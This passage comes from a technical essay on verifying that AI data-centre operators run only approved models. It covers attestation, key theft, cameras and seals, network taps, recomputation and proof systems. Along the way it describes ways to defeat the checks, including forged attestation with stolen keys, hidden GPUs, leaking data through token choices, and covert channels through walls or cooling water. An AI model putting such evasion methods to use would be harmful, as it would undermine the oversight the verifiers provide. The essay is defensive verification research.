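| Copying a key with a temporary interposer, as in TEE.fail | possibly nothing | continuous monitoring, or a seal that records the opening |
| Forging launch measurements with DDRop | an interposer, for as long as the operator requests false reports | surprise inspections |
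| Extracting a key from a processor in a laboratory | a missing, replaced or damaged processor | frequent inventory checks |
| Using a key from a spare server elsewhere | nothing in the building | the verifier's own list of processors |

Continuous monitoring matters most against key theft, because a few minutes of access can make every later inspection useless. Repeated inspections are a reasonable defence against attacks that need extra hardware to stay in many servers for months.

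### Cameras, locks and people on site

Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and door controls that they can verify. An AI company could then prove from moment to moment that it was meeting its security requirements. Aarne says that much of the technology exists but lacks the precise standards governments need before they can mandate it or make agreements about it.

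A verifier would need to know that the pictures from such a camera were recent and complete. The camera could sign every frame together with the time and a hash of the previous frame, so that nobody could cut out ten minutes unnoticed. But an operator could hold a photograph of a quiet aisle in front of the lens. To rule that out, the verifier could switch a lamp in the room on and off in a random pattern and look for the pattern in the video.

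A camera that works 99.9% of the time is off for almost nine hours a year. That is equivalent to 35 periods of 15 minutes, and one such period may be enough for the TEE.fail attack. Two cameras with independent faults would both be off at the same time for only about half a minute a year. But the operator controls the electricity and could switch off both, so the cameras need batteries. After any longer gap, the verifier could take the affected servers off its list until an inspector has examined and reset them.

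Each rack could have two locks, like a safe-deposit box, so that neither the operator nor the verifier can open it alone. Firefighters would need a way to override the locks, and the verifier would have to treat every override as a possible intrusion. An engineer might also reach a server by unscrewing the back of the rack, so the locks work best within view of the cameras.

Resident inspectors could hold the verifier's keys and deal with problems on the spot. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, so the verifier would need to employ about five people, or ten if they always worked in pairs to make bribery harder. Employing them would cost little compared with a data centre full of AI chips.

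Inspectors would spend much of their time watching repairs. If 5% of GPUs needed repair each year, a fleet of 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each would need about 400 repairs, or slightly more than one a day. An inspector could watch each repair, check the new part against its custody record and photograph the memory slots before the technician closed the lid. A processor reported as broken may still contain a valid key, so the verifier should take it off the list before it leaves the building.

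The attestation system can also help guard the servers. A technician normally has to switch a server off to fit an interposer, and nobody can forge that server's reports before extracting its key. If the verifier requested a report from every server once a minute, it would notice the interruption. Most interruptions would come from updates and crashes, but reviewers would know which minutes of video to watch.

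Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claims. They would complement the cameras, since a technician may know why the company asked for an unusual repair.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Every camera and lock in this scheme would stay on the operator's premises. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades. They measure another country's objects in that country's buildings, and the owner (called the host in arms control) may want to falsify the result. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron) explains that both sides have to trust the equipment. The host wants it to protect secret information about its weapons, and the inspecting country wants correct results.

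Arms control specialists call the host's checks "certification" and the inspecting side's checks "authentication", but the terms aren't universal. PNNL, a US national laboratory, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "authentication" for checks on data and "vulnerability assessment" for checks on equipment.

Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that which side needs to worry about a device depends more on who last had sole control of it than on who bought it. A shop-bought instrument counts as the host's if the host has it ready before the inspectors arrive. By the same rule, a regulator's camera would count as the operator's if the operator's technicians had sole access to it for one night.

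New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, gave hosts many such opportunities. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes its rules for equipment that inspectors brought with them. The inspecting country had to send the equipment, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could then partly take apart the devices the inspectors would use, during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between inspections.

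This was tolerable under the treaty because the measurements were very simple. Inspectors used neutron counters, mostly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They checked that a counter responded to a test source, but did little or nothing to look for tampering in its software. Such a check can't detect a hidden switch that makes a device work properly in tests and give false readings in real use.

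Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with the resources of a state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. They built a demonstration radiation detector and attacked it as such a host might. Their hidden script replaced functions in a standard software library, so that the detector counted a random 10% of gamma rays twice during the hour of the inspection. A country could then remove 10% of the nuclear material from each warhead and still pass. The script did not change the measurement program, so a hash of the program's source code would have looked normal. Similarly, an unmeasured launch setting on an AI server could let a host change how the server behaves without changing the hash of its software.

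As a defence, the researchers propose running the instrument through a secret random series of settings, including false dates and times, before the host gets it. The inspectors later repeat the series and compare the results, which they must do before the host can undo its changes. This tests the hardware and software together, and it detected both kinds of tampering that the researchers tried. A verifier could test its cameras in a similar way, with random changes to the clock and the lighting.

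Brotz suggests inspecting equipment at every step of its development. Both sides agree on the functions it should have, then compare each design with the one before it, from the circuit diagram to the finished board. They can use hashes to check that a finished program exactly matches an approved copy. It is much harder to show that a circuit does everything in its specification and nothing else. Brotz expects the circuit comparisons to leave some doubt and notes that many of the necessary tools don't exist yet.

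Decades of work have produced workable rules for simple instruments, including who may handle them and when, but no reliable way to prove that a complex digital device can be trusted. Vavrek and colleagues still call this problem, authentication, unsolved. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an analogue system that avoids digital chips because nobody can yet completely inspect circuits with such small features. The system could tell a fake made of depleted uranium from an item of highly enriched uranium without revealing other details of the isotopes, but a server processor has no analogue substitute.

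AI inspectors would have an easier time with secrecy. A camera facing the rack doors reveals repair schedules and the number of staff, but no model weights, so an operator has less reason to insist on taking the camera apart. The closest nuclear precedent may be IAEA safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons, where inspectors often leave equipment in locked cabinets at power plants and protect it with tags, seals and video cameras. But *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by vulnerability assessors, warns that seals are especially likely to become security theatre, phoney measures that make people feel safer. A verifier should therefore pay experts to attack its own cameras and seals, and publish how often they succeed.

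### When the risk of detection deters an operator

A verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible if the operator is a covert adversary, which gains only if the cheating stays secret. It has to make cheating a bad bet. If p is the chance of detection, L the penalty and G the gain, the operator should stay honest when:

p × L > G

A provider that could save $5 million by serving a cheaper model, but would lose $100 million of business if customers found out, would break even on cheating at a 5% chance of detection. Any higher chance should deter it. But if the provider could cheat by copying one key, and monthly sampling had only a 0.3% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be about $1.5 billion. Continuous monitoring with a 90% chance of detection would reduce the necessary penalty to less than $6 million.

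A fairly modest system may be enough against a rogue employee, because the employee risks prison and the company has its own reasons to check the cameras and logs. The system may fail against someone who works for a foreign intelligence service and plans to leave the country before the next inspection.

A whole company is harder to deter. If early release of an unapproved model were worth $2 billion and the penalty were $5 billion, the verifier would need a detection chance above 40%. A bigger fine can't always make up for a low chance of detection, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Managers who expect the company to fail unless it wins the race may also ignore the fine. Criminal penalties for managers would probably help more than bigger fines.

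For a state, the penalty might be sanctions or the end of the treaty, and the other side could respond by building the same model. These consequences may be enough to deter cheating if both states value the agreement. If a state believes that a few months' lead would give it a permanent advantage, even certain detection might not deter it. In that case, the verifier has to detect cheating early enough for the other side to react.

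The operator also has to believe the verifier's estimate of p. The verifier can keep its inspection dates secret, but it should let operators see how well the system performs in tests.

### False alarms and excuses

The penalty applies only if the verifier can prove that something illegal happened. If monitoring detects 90% of intrusions but only 30% of the detected ones lead to proof, the operator faces a 27% chance of punishment.

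Accidental damage makes it harder to prove that an operator broke a seal deliberately. Suppose inspectors check the seal on each of 1,000 servers every quarter, and technicians accidentally damage 0.5% of them. The inspectors will find about five damaged seals each time, or about six if the operator has broken into one server. If the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance of a break-in during any quarter, the chance that a particular damaged seal came from one is only about one in 500. A regulator that treated every damaged seal as a break-in would nearly always be wrong. An unusually high number would be better evidence, since fifteen or more damaged seals would happen by chance less than once in 4,000 quarters, but an operator that wants only one key doesn't need to break that many.

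A less sensitive alarm gives fewer false alarms but misses more intrusions. Vavrek and colleagues face the same tradeoff with their detector, because radioactive decay is random and two measurements never match exactly, even when no one cheats. They point out that the chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons.

The verifier can avoid much of this problem by suspending servers as a precaution rather than a punishment. Whenever a seal breaks or a camera fails, it can suspend the server until an inspection and a reset. The operator loses the use of one server for a few days whether or not anyone cheated, so the verifier doesn't have to accuse anyone, and a dishonest operator gains little by inventing an excuse. If the operator damages many other seals to hide a theft, it loses the use of those servers too.

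Punishment needs a slower procedure that both sides accept before the first alarm. It might start with a request for the video and the repair log, then move to opening the server, and end with examining the circuit board in a laboratory with both sides present. Between rival states, the host might refuse one of these steps, citing military secrets. The agreement should therefore specify what happens after a refusal, and the affected servers should at least stay off the verifier's list.

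## Checks that do not depend on a trusted processor

Guards and cameras protect the machines on the verifier's list, but a different machine may be handling customers' requests. A valid attestation report can't rule out an unlisted server or a second virtual machine on the same hardware as the attested one. The processor isolates virtual machines from each other, so even software that works as intended in the attested one can't detect the second.

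Gloria Z gives a rough estimate of what a small hidden share could do. Suppose a company declares that the 10,000 GPUs in its data centre only run approved models, but it secretly uses 1% of them for something else. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden ones reach 10²⁴ operations after:

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

That total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. In an audit of served models, an operator could use the same 1% to run an unapproved model for about one customer in a hundred, while every declared machine sent accurate reports.

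### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

A hidden machine is of little use to the operator until its results leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose to monitor the cables instead of the processors. Their design relies on network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint all the traffic on a cable. It works in six steps:

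1. The operator routes every link between the cluster and the outside world through a gateway. The gateway sits behind the point where the operator removes the internet encryption, so it usually handles readable traffic.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message, such as freely chosen numbers in the header. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
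3. A hash processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The operator stores the contents, with a record of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a closed facility.
6. The facility runs the declared model on the stored prompts, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hashes. The verifier learns the outcome but doesn't see the data.

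An operator that used an undeclared machine to answer a prompt would still have to send the answer through the gateway. The verifier would receive a hash of the answer before the operator knew whether the verifier would check it. If the verifier did check, the operator would have to show that the approved model produces that answer to that prompt. The operator couldn't substitute a different prompt later, because the gateway also hashes incoming traffic.

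As in nuclear inspections, the verifier worries about false results and the operator about leaked secrets. A single chip could satisfy both only if both trusted its designer and its factory. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side instead trusts its own device and checks the other's through optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre and contain no circuits that anyone could reprogram.

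| Part of the system | Who trusts it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | verifier | the operator receives a copy of every hash and recomputes it from its own data |
| Device that re-times the outgoing hashes | operator | the verifier's hash processor compares a copy of the output with what it sent |
| Random numbers for the packet headers | each side trusts its own generator | both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them, then combine them |
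| Gateway that rewrites the packets | neither side has to | both sides compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Stored prompts and answers | operator | the verifier compares them with hashes it already holds |

The random numbers are an example of why two devices can replace a shared one. If the two sides combine their numbers bit by bit, the result is random as long as at least one side was honest. Both sides have already committed to their numbers, so neither can adjust its own to suit the other's.

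The verifier's device is still on the operator's premises. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes that taps sign their hashes and notes that the signing key needs physical protection. An operator that extracted the key could forge the traffic record, much as it could forge an attestation report. But a tap is much easier to seal than a GPU server, and one of the enclosures banks use for their cryptographic keys might be suitable.

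Hashes can also reveal too much. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 200,000, so a verifier that received a separate hash for every token could hash the whole vocabulary, look for matches, and read the model's answers. This method resembles the dictionary that TEE.fail built from repeated ciphertexts. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

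Storage is affordable. The operator of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens per second would need to keep an estimated 1,260 petabytes a year at most. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the cluster. Customers' objections might be a bigger obstacle than the cost, since the operator would have to keep every conversation for as long as the agreement required.

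### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

A model often gives different answers even with the same weights, prompt and random seed, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. If each result is rounded to four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge.

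*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token. Its method avoids this problem by feeding the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checking each token in its original context, so a single difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

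The operator and the verifier also share the random seed. To choose a token, the software gives each candidate i a score ℓᵢ from the model, adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by a temperature T, and picks the highest total. If the verifier would have picked token v and the operator declared token c, the discrepancy is:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

The score is zero when the tokens match, small when rounding changed a close choice, and large when the declared token was a poor candidate. The verifier averages the score over many tokens.

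Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts. For each model they compared five honest configurations, with different GPUs or software, and four faulty ones. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. They then measured how many tokens a verifier needed to recognise each fault almost perfectly, with false alarms limited to 1%:

| Fault | The two 8-billion-parameter models | Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed honest GPUs |
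|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100 to 500 tokens | a few thousand tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | a few thousand tokens |
| Working memory of the conversation rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | detected reliably |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | at most a few thousand tokens | not detected reliably |

For the larger model, the test worked better when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, and it caught even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. The results for mixed hardware leave out one honest configuration of this model because its rounding differences were about as large as those caused by the 8-bit working memory. A verifier therefore has to decide in advance which software is acceptable.

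These results are encouraging for an audit, but the faulty configurations did not include a different or fine-tuned model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that rounding errors from honest computation follow a predictable pattern, and that substituting another model causes much larger errors. That seems likely for a wholly different model. A small adapter that changes the model's behaviour only on certain topics would be harder to detect, because most answers would stay the same.

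Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier that tested 1,000 honest batches of answers a day would get about ten false alarms, so it would have to test more answers before accusing anyone.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed copies, or fingerprints, of the model's internal calculations, which revealed 4-bit weights after only two tokens. But an operator could write an answer with an unapproved model, run the approved model over the finished text, and submit valid fingerprints. This wouldn't help a provider trying to save money, since it would still have to run the approved model. A company that wants to use an unapproved model might accept the extra expense, so the verifier should also check the choice of tokens.

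### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a verifier doesn't have to tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary inference software. Repeated runs matched bit for bit if they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, division of the model between GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). Only the batch size keeps changing during normal service, so the operator would have to log one extra number for each step of the calculation.

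The exceptions were some models with weights rounded to integers. One piece of the software that ran them let parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finished. Replacing it made Qwen 3 8B reproducible again. A verifier could therefore require operators to avoid such software, although an operator that has invested heavily in it might object.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on ordinary CPUs, so the verifier wouldn't need the same GPU as the operator or have to trust any GPU. The program matched the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B exactly on four types of NVIDIA GPU, and it reproduced all 71 million values compared in an attention layer. It doesn't yet work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. The results from these models did match in repeated runs on real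 GPUs.

Checking for an exact match can also reveal work that the operator hid on a declared GPU, because secretly adding its own requests to a batch would usually change the rounding of the declared answers. However, when the GPUs read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size had no effect on the results. Some newer software also deliberately prevents batch size from affecting results. A verifier that wants this evidence may have to forbid such software, even though the software makes the rest of the recomputation easier.

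The verifier only needs to recompute a sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of answers come from an unapproved model, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% do, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance. At average prompt lengths, and with a tenfold allowance for the extra computation of imitating GPUs, 3,200 checks a day would keep about 30 server CPUs busy. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the operator's business. But if the operator gives the unapproved model to only one customer in a million, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

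Exact matching also makes it harder to smuggle data out. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, an operator can encode a secret message by choosing between almost equally good tokens, a choice that exact matching removes. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full speed could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

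The closed facility could also use confidential computing. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers rerun parts of a provider's work inside a TEE and compare the results with hashes that the provider recorded earlier. They can split the work among several TEEs to speed it up. An audit would need to keep these TEEs away from the operator, who could otherwise attack them in the same ways as the original machines. Protecting a few machines in a neutral building would be much easier than protecting the whole fleet.

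### Memory challenges and cryptographic proofs

A memory challenge checks what is on a GPU at a particular moment, whereas recomputation checks answers after the fact. Gloria Z describes having a GPU run a quick calculation on data it supposedly holds, such as part of the approved weights. A GPU that has to fetch the data from elsewhere should return the result too late to pass.

Suppose an operator has deleted 10% of the approved weights from a GPU to make room for something else. If the verifier asks about 50 random pieces, the chance that all of them are still there is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But GPUs in one rack exchange data so quickly that another GPU could supply a missing piece with very little delay, and the verifier would probably need a measuring device close to each server to detect it. A correct answer also doesn't show that the GPU uses those weights for its customers. The verifier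 would have to fill the remaining memory with random data and challenge that as well, which would interrupt the service.

Zero-knowledge proofs would make much of this equipment unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing its secret inputs, so the operator could prove that an answer came from the approved weights without showing anyone the weights or the prompt. But the proofs are slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system called zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitments. At that rate, the proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, and the commitments about another 23.

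Newer systems save time by proving only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide one run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces. The operator commits to the values that pass between the pieces, then proves the first and last pieces and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a computer with two terabytes of memory, and the verifier checked the result in 46 seconds. At the same average time per piece, a full proof would take about 11 hours.

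A partial proof gives limited assurance about any single answer. If exactly one of the 161 pieces in the middle is false, three random checks have a 1.9% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 separate audits of the same fault. The verifier must also choose the pieces after the operator has committed. Otherwise, the operator could change its commitment until the random choice missed the false piece, and on the small model GPT-2 each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

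Lim and Yong's system doesn't yet hide the operator's secrets. Its proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which picked the same most likely token as the original only about 85% of the time in their test. An operator would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to cover what customers received. For now, recomputation is the more practical check for large models, although proofs could replace the closed facility if they took much less computation.

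### What taps cost and what they miss

Taps at the boundary are cheap because language models produce little data. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 H100 GPUs serving customers sends out less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even if the real traffic were 100 times higher, the hardware for a data centre of 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the data centre's total cost. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trades.

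Taps inside the data centre would give the verifier more evidence, such as which weights the servers load and which intermediate results they exchange. Cankaya estimates that tapping the storage network would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the cost of the data centre, and that tapping the optical links between GPUs would add 0.2% to 1.5%. The traffic between GPUs is so heavy that a verifier could record only random samples. Many of the fastest links are copper cables inside a rack, and tapping those would require help from the chip makers and at least a year of preparation.

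None of this works if the operator can send data around the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* leaves this problem to physical security, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines it in detail. Researchers have sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall using radio waves from a computer's ordinary memory chips. With special equipment, others have sent 17 million bits per second through steel as ultrasound. Power cables and cooling water can carry signals too.

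MIRI doesn't try to block every signal. The highest possible data rate C of a hidden channel depends on its frequency range B and on the strength of the signal S compared with the noise N:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

Metal enclosures and filters weaken the signal, while jammers add noise. Limiting a channel with a bandwidth of one gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. The plan also includes sensors to detect suspicious signals, and a point in the cooling system where water falls through open air, so that no unbroken column of water leaves the enclosure.

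MIRI would accept a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years. That limit is sensible for preventing the theft of weights or a secret training run spread over several sites, but less reassuring for an audit of answers. A token needs about 17 bits, so the same channel could carry almost 300 tokens per second, which would be far too little for a commercial service but enough for a small team to use a forbidden model in secret. The team could hide its questions in ordinary prompts, because the gateway doesn't limit hidden messages going in.

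The materials for the enclosures would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and inspectors, who would probably cost more than the enclosures. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. These figures come from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype. The gateway is also still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

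This approach also needs guarded premises, because the operator must not be able to lay an extra cable, remove a filter or replace a tap. But a brief lapse in security would usually do less damage than it does with attestation. An operator who has copied an attestation key can use it without returning to the server, whereas a hidden cable or transmitter must stay in place for as long as it is used, which gives inspectors many chances to find it. The main exception is the tap's own signing key, which should have the strongest protection.

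### Whether to keep looking for a chip that both sides trust

Researchers disagree about which approach deserves more work. Gloria Z would build on commercial attestation. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and others already use TEEs for private AI services, because customers want privacy and companies hope to profit from providing it. Their apps check attestation reports at every connection, and their engineers must solve many of the problems an auditor would face, such as extending protection to GPUs and making the software open to inspection. Governments could add a few checks to this system instead of forcing companies to build a new one. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that the hardware is hard to audit.

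However, customers pay for only some of the checks an audit needs. A customer who wants privacy cares whether strangers can read a conversation, but has little reason to pay for proof that the data centre contains no undeclared GPUs. Most customers also trust the cloud company, so commercial demand may produce excellent software checks while leaving the memory bus exposed to the owner for years.

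Others would stop looking for a processor that rival states can both trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique for verifying chip manufacturing gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody could repair a hidden flaw once the chips were in use. Taps work with the AI chips that companies already own, and each side can buy its monitoring devices from its own suppliers. This argument is strongest for a treaty between rival states. A domestic regulator would find it hard to justify a guarded perimeter around every data centre.

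The alternative also moves some of the difficulty to the closed facility, which has to run a large model, protect the operator's secrets and give results that both sides accept. That makes it far more complicated than a tap. Companies have no commercial reason to build it, and many would resist storing all their customers' conversations for it. The disagreement is mostly about priorities, since Cankaya says trusted chips and monitored taps can work together.

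### What each method adds to the other

The two methods fail in different situations, so an operator that defeats one may still be caught by the other:

| What the operator does | Attestation checked by customers' software | Boundary taps with recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Serves 1% of customers from an unattested machine in the same building | rejects those connections | very likely finds a false answer within a few hundred checks |
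| Forges reports for the whole service with a stolen key | accepts the forgeries | finds answers that the approved model didn't produce |
| Gives one customer in a million a different model, without a stolen key | rejects the connection | will probably miss it |
| Uses a hidden model whose results never leave the building | has no connection to check | records no results, though memory challenges might reveal the model |
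| Serves customers from an undeclared data centre, without a stolen key | rejects those connections | records nothing |

Attestation can protect every connection, but an operator who steals one key can undermine all of that protection. The stolen key doesn't help the operator pass recomputation, though this checks only a sample of answers. To get away with a small deception, the operator may therefore need to steal a key and keep its share of false answers low. If it forged reports for the whole service, even a modest sample would expose it.

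Encryption complicates combining the methods. In many private AI services, the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, so the taps can hash only encrypted data, which the operator has no key to decrypt later. If a conversation is challenged, the measured software could release its key to the closed facility after the connection ends. Customers would lose some privacy, although Gloria Z suggests doing the recomputation in another confidential virtual machine so that no person has to read the conversation.

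An operator could still defeat both methods by stealing the key of a listed processor and using it in an undeclared data centre. Customers' software would accept the reports, and the answers would never pass a tap. To catch this, the software could send the verifier the time and fingerprint of each of a few randomly chosen conversations. The operator would then have to find each one in the hashed traffic of the declared data centre, which it could not do for a conversation that took place elsewhere.
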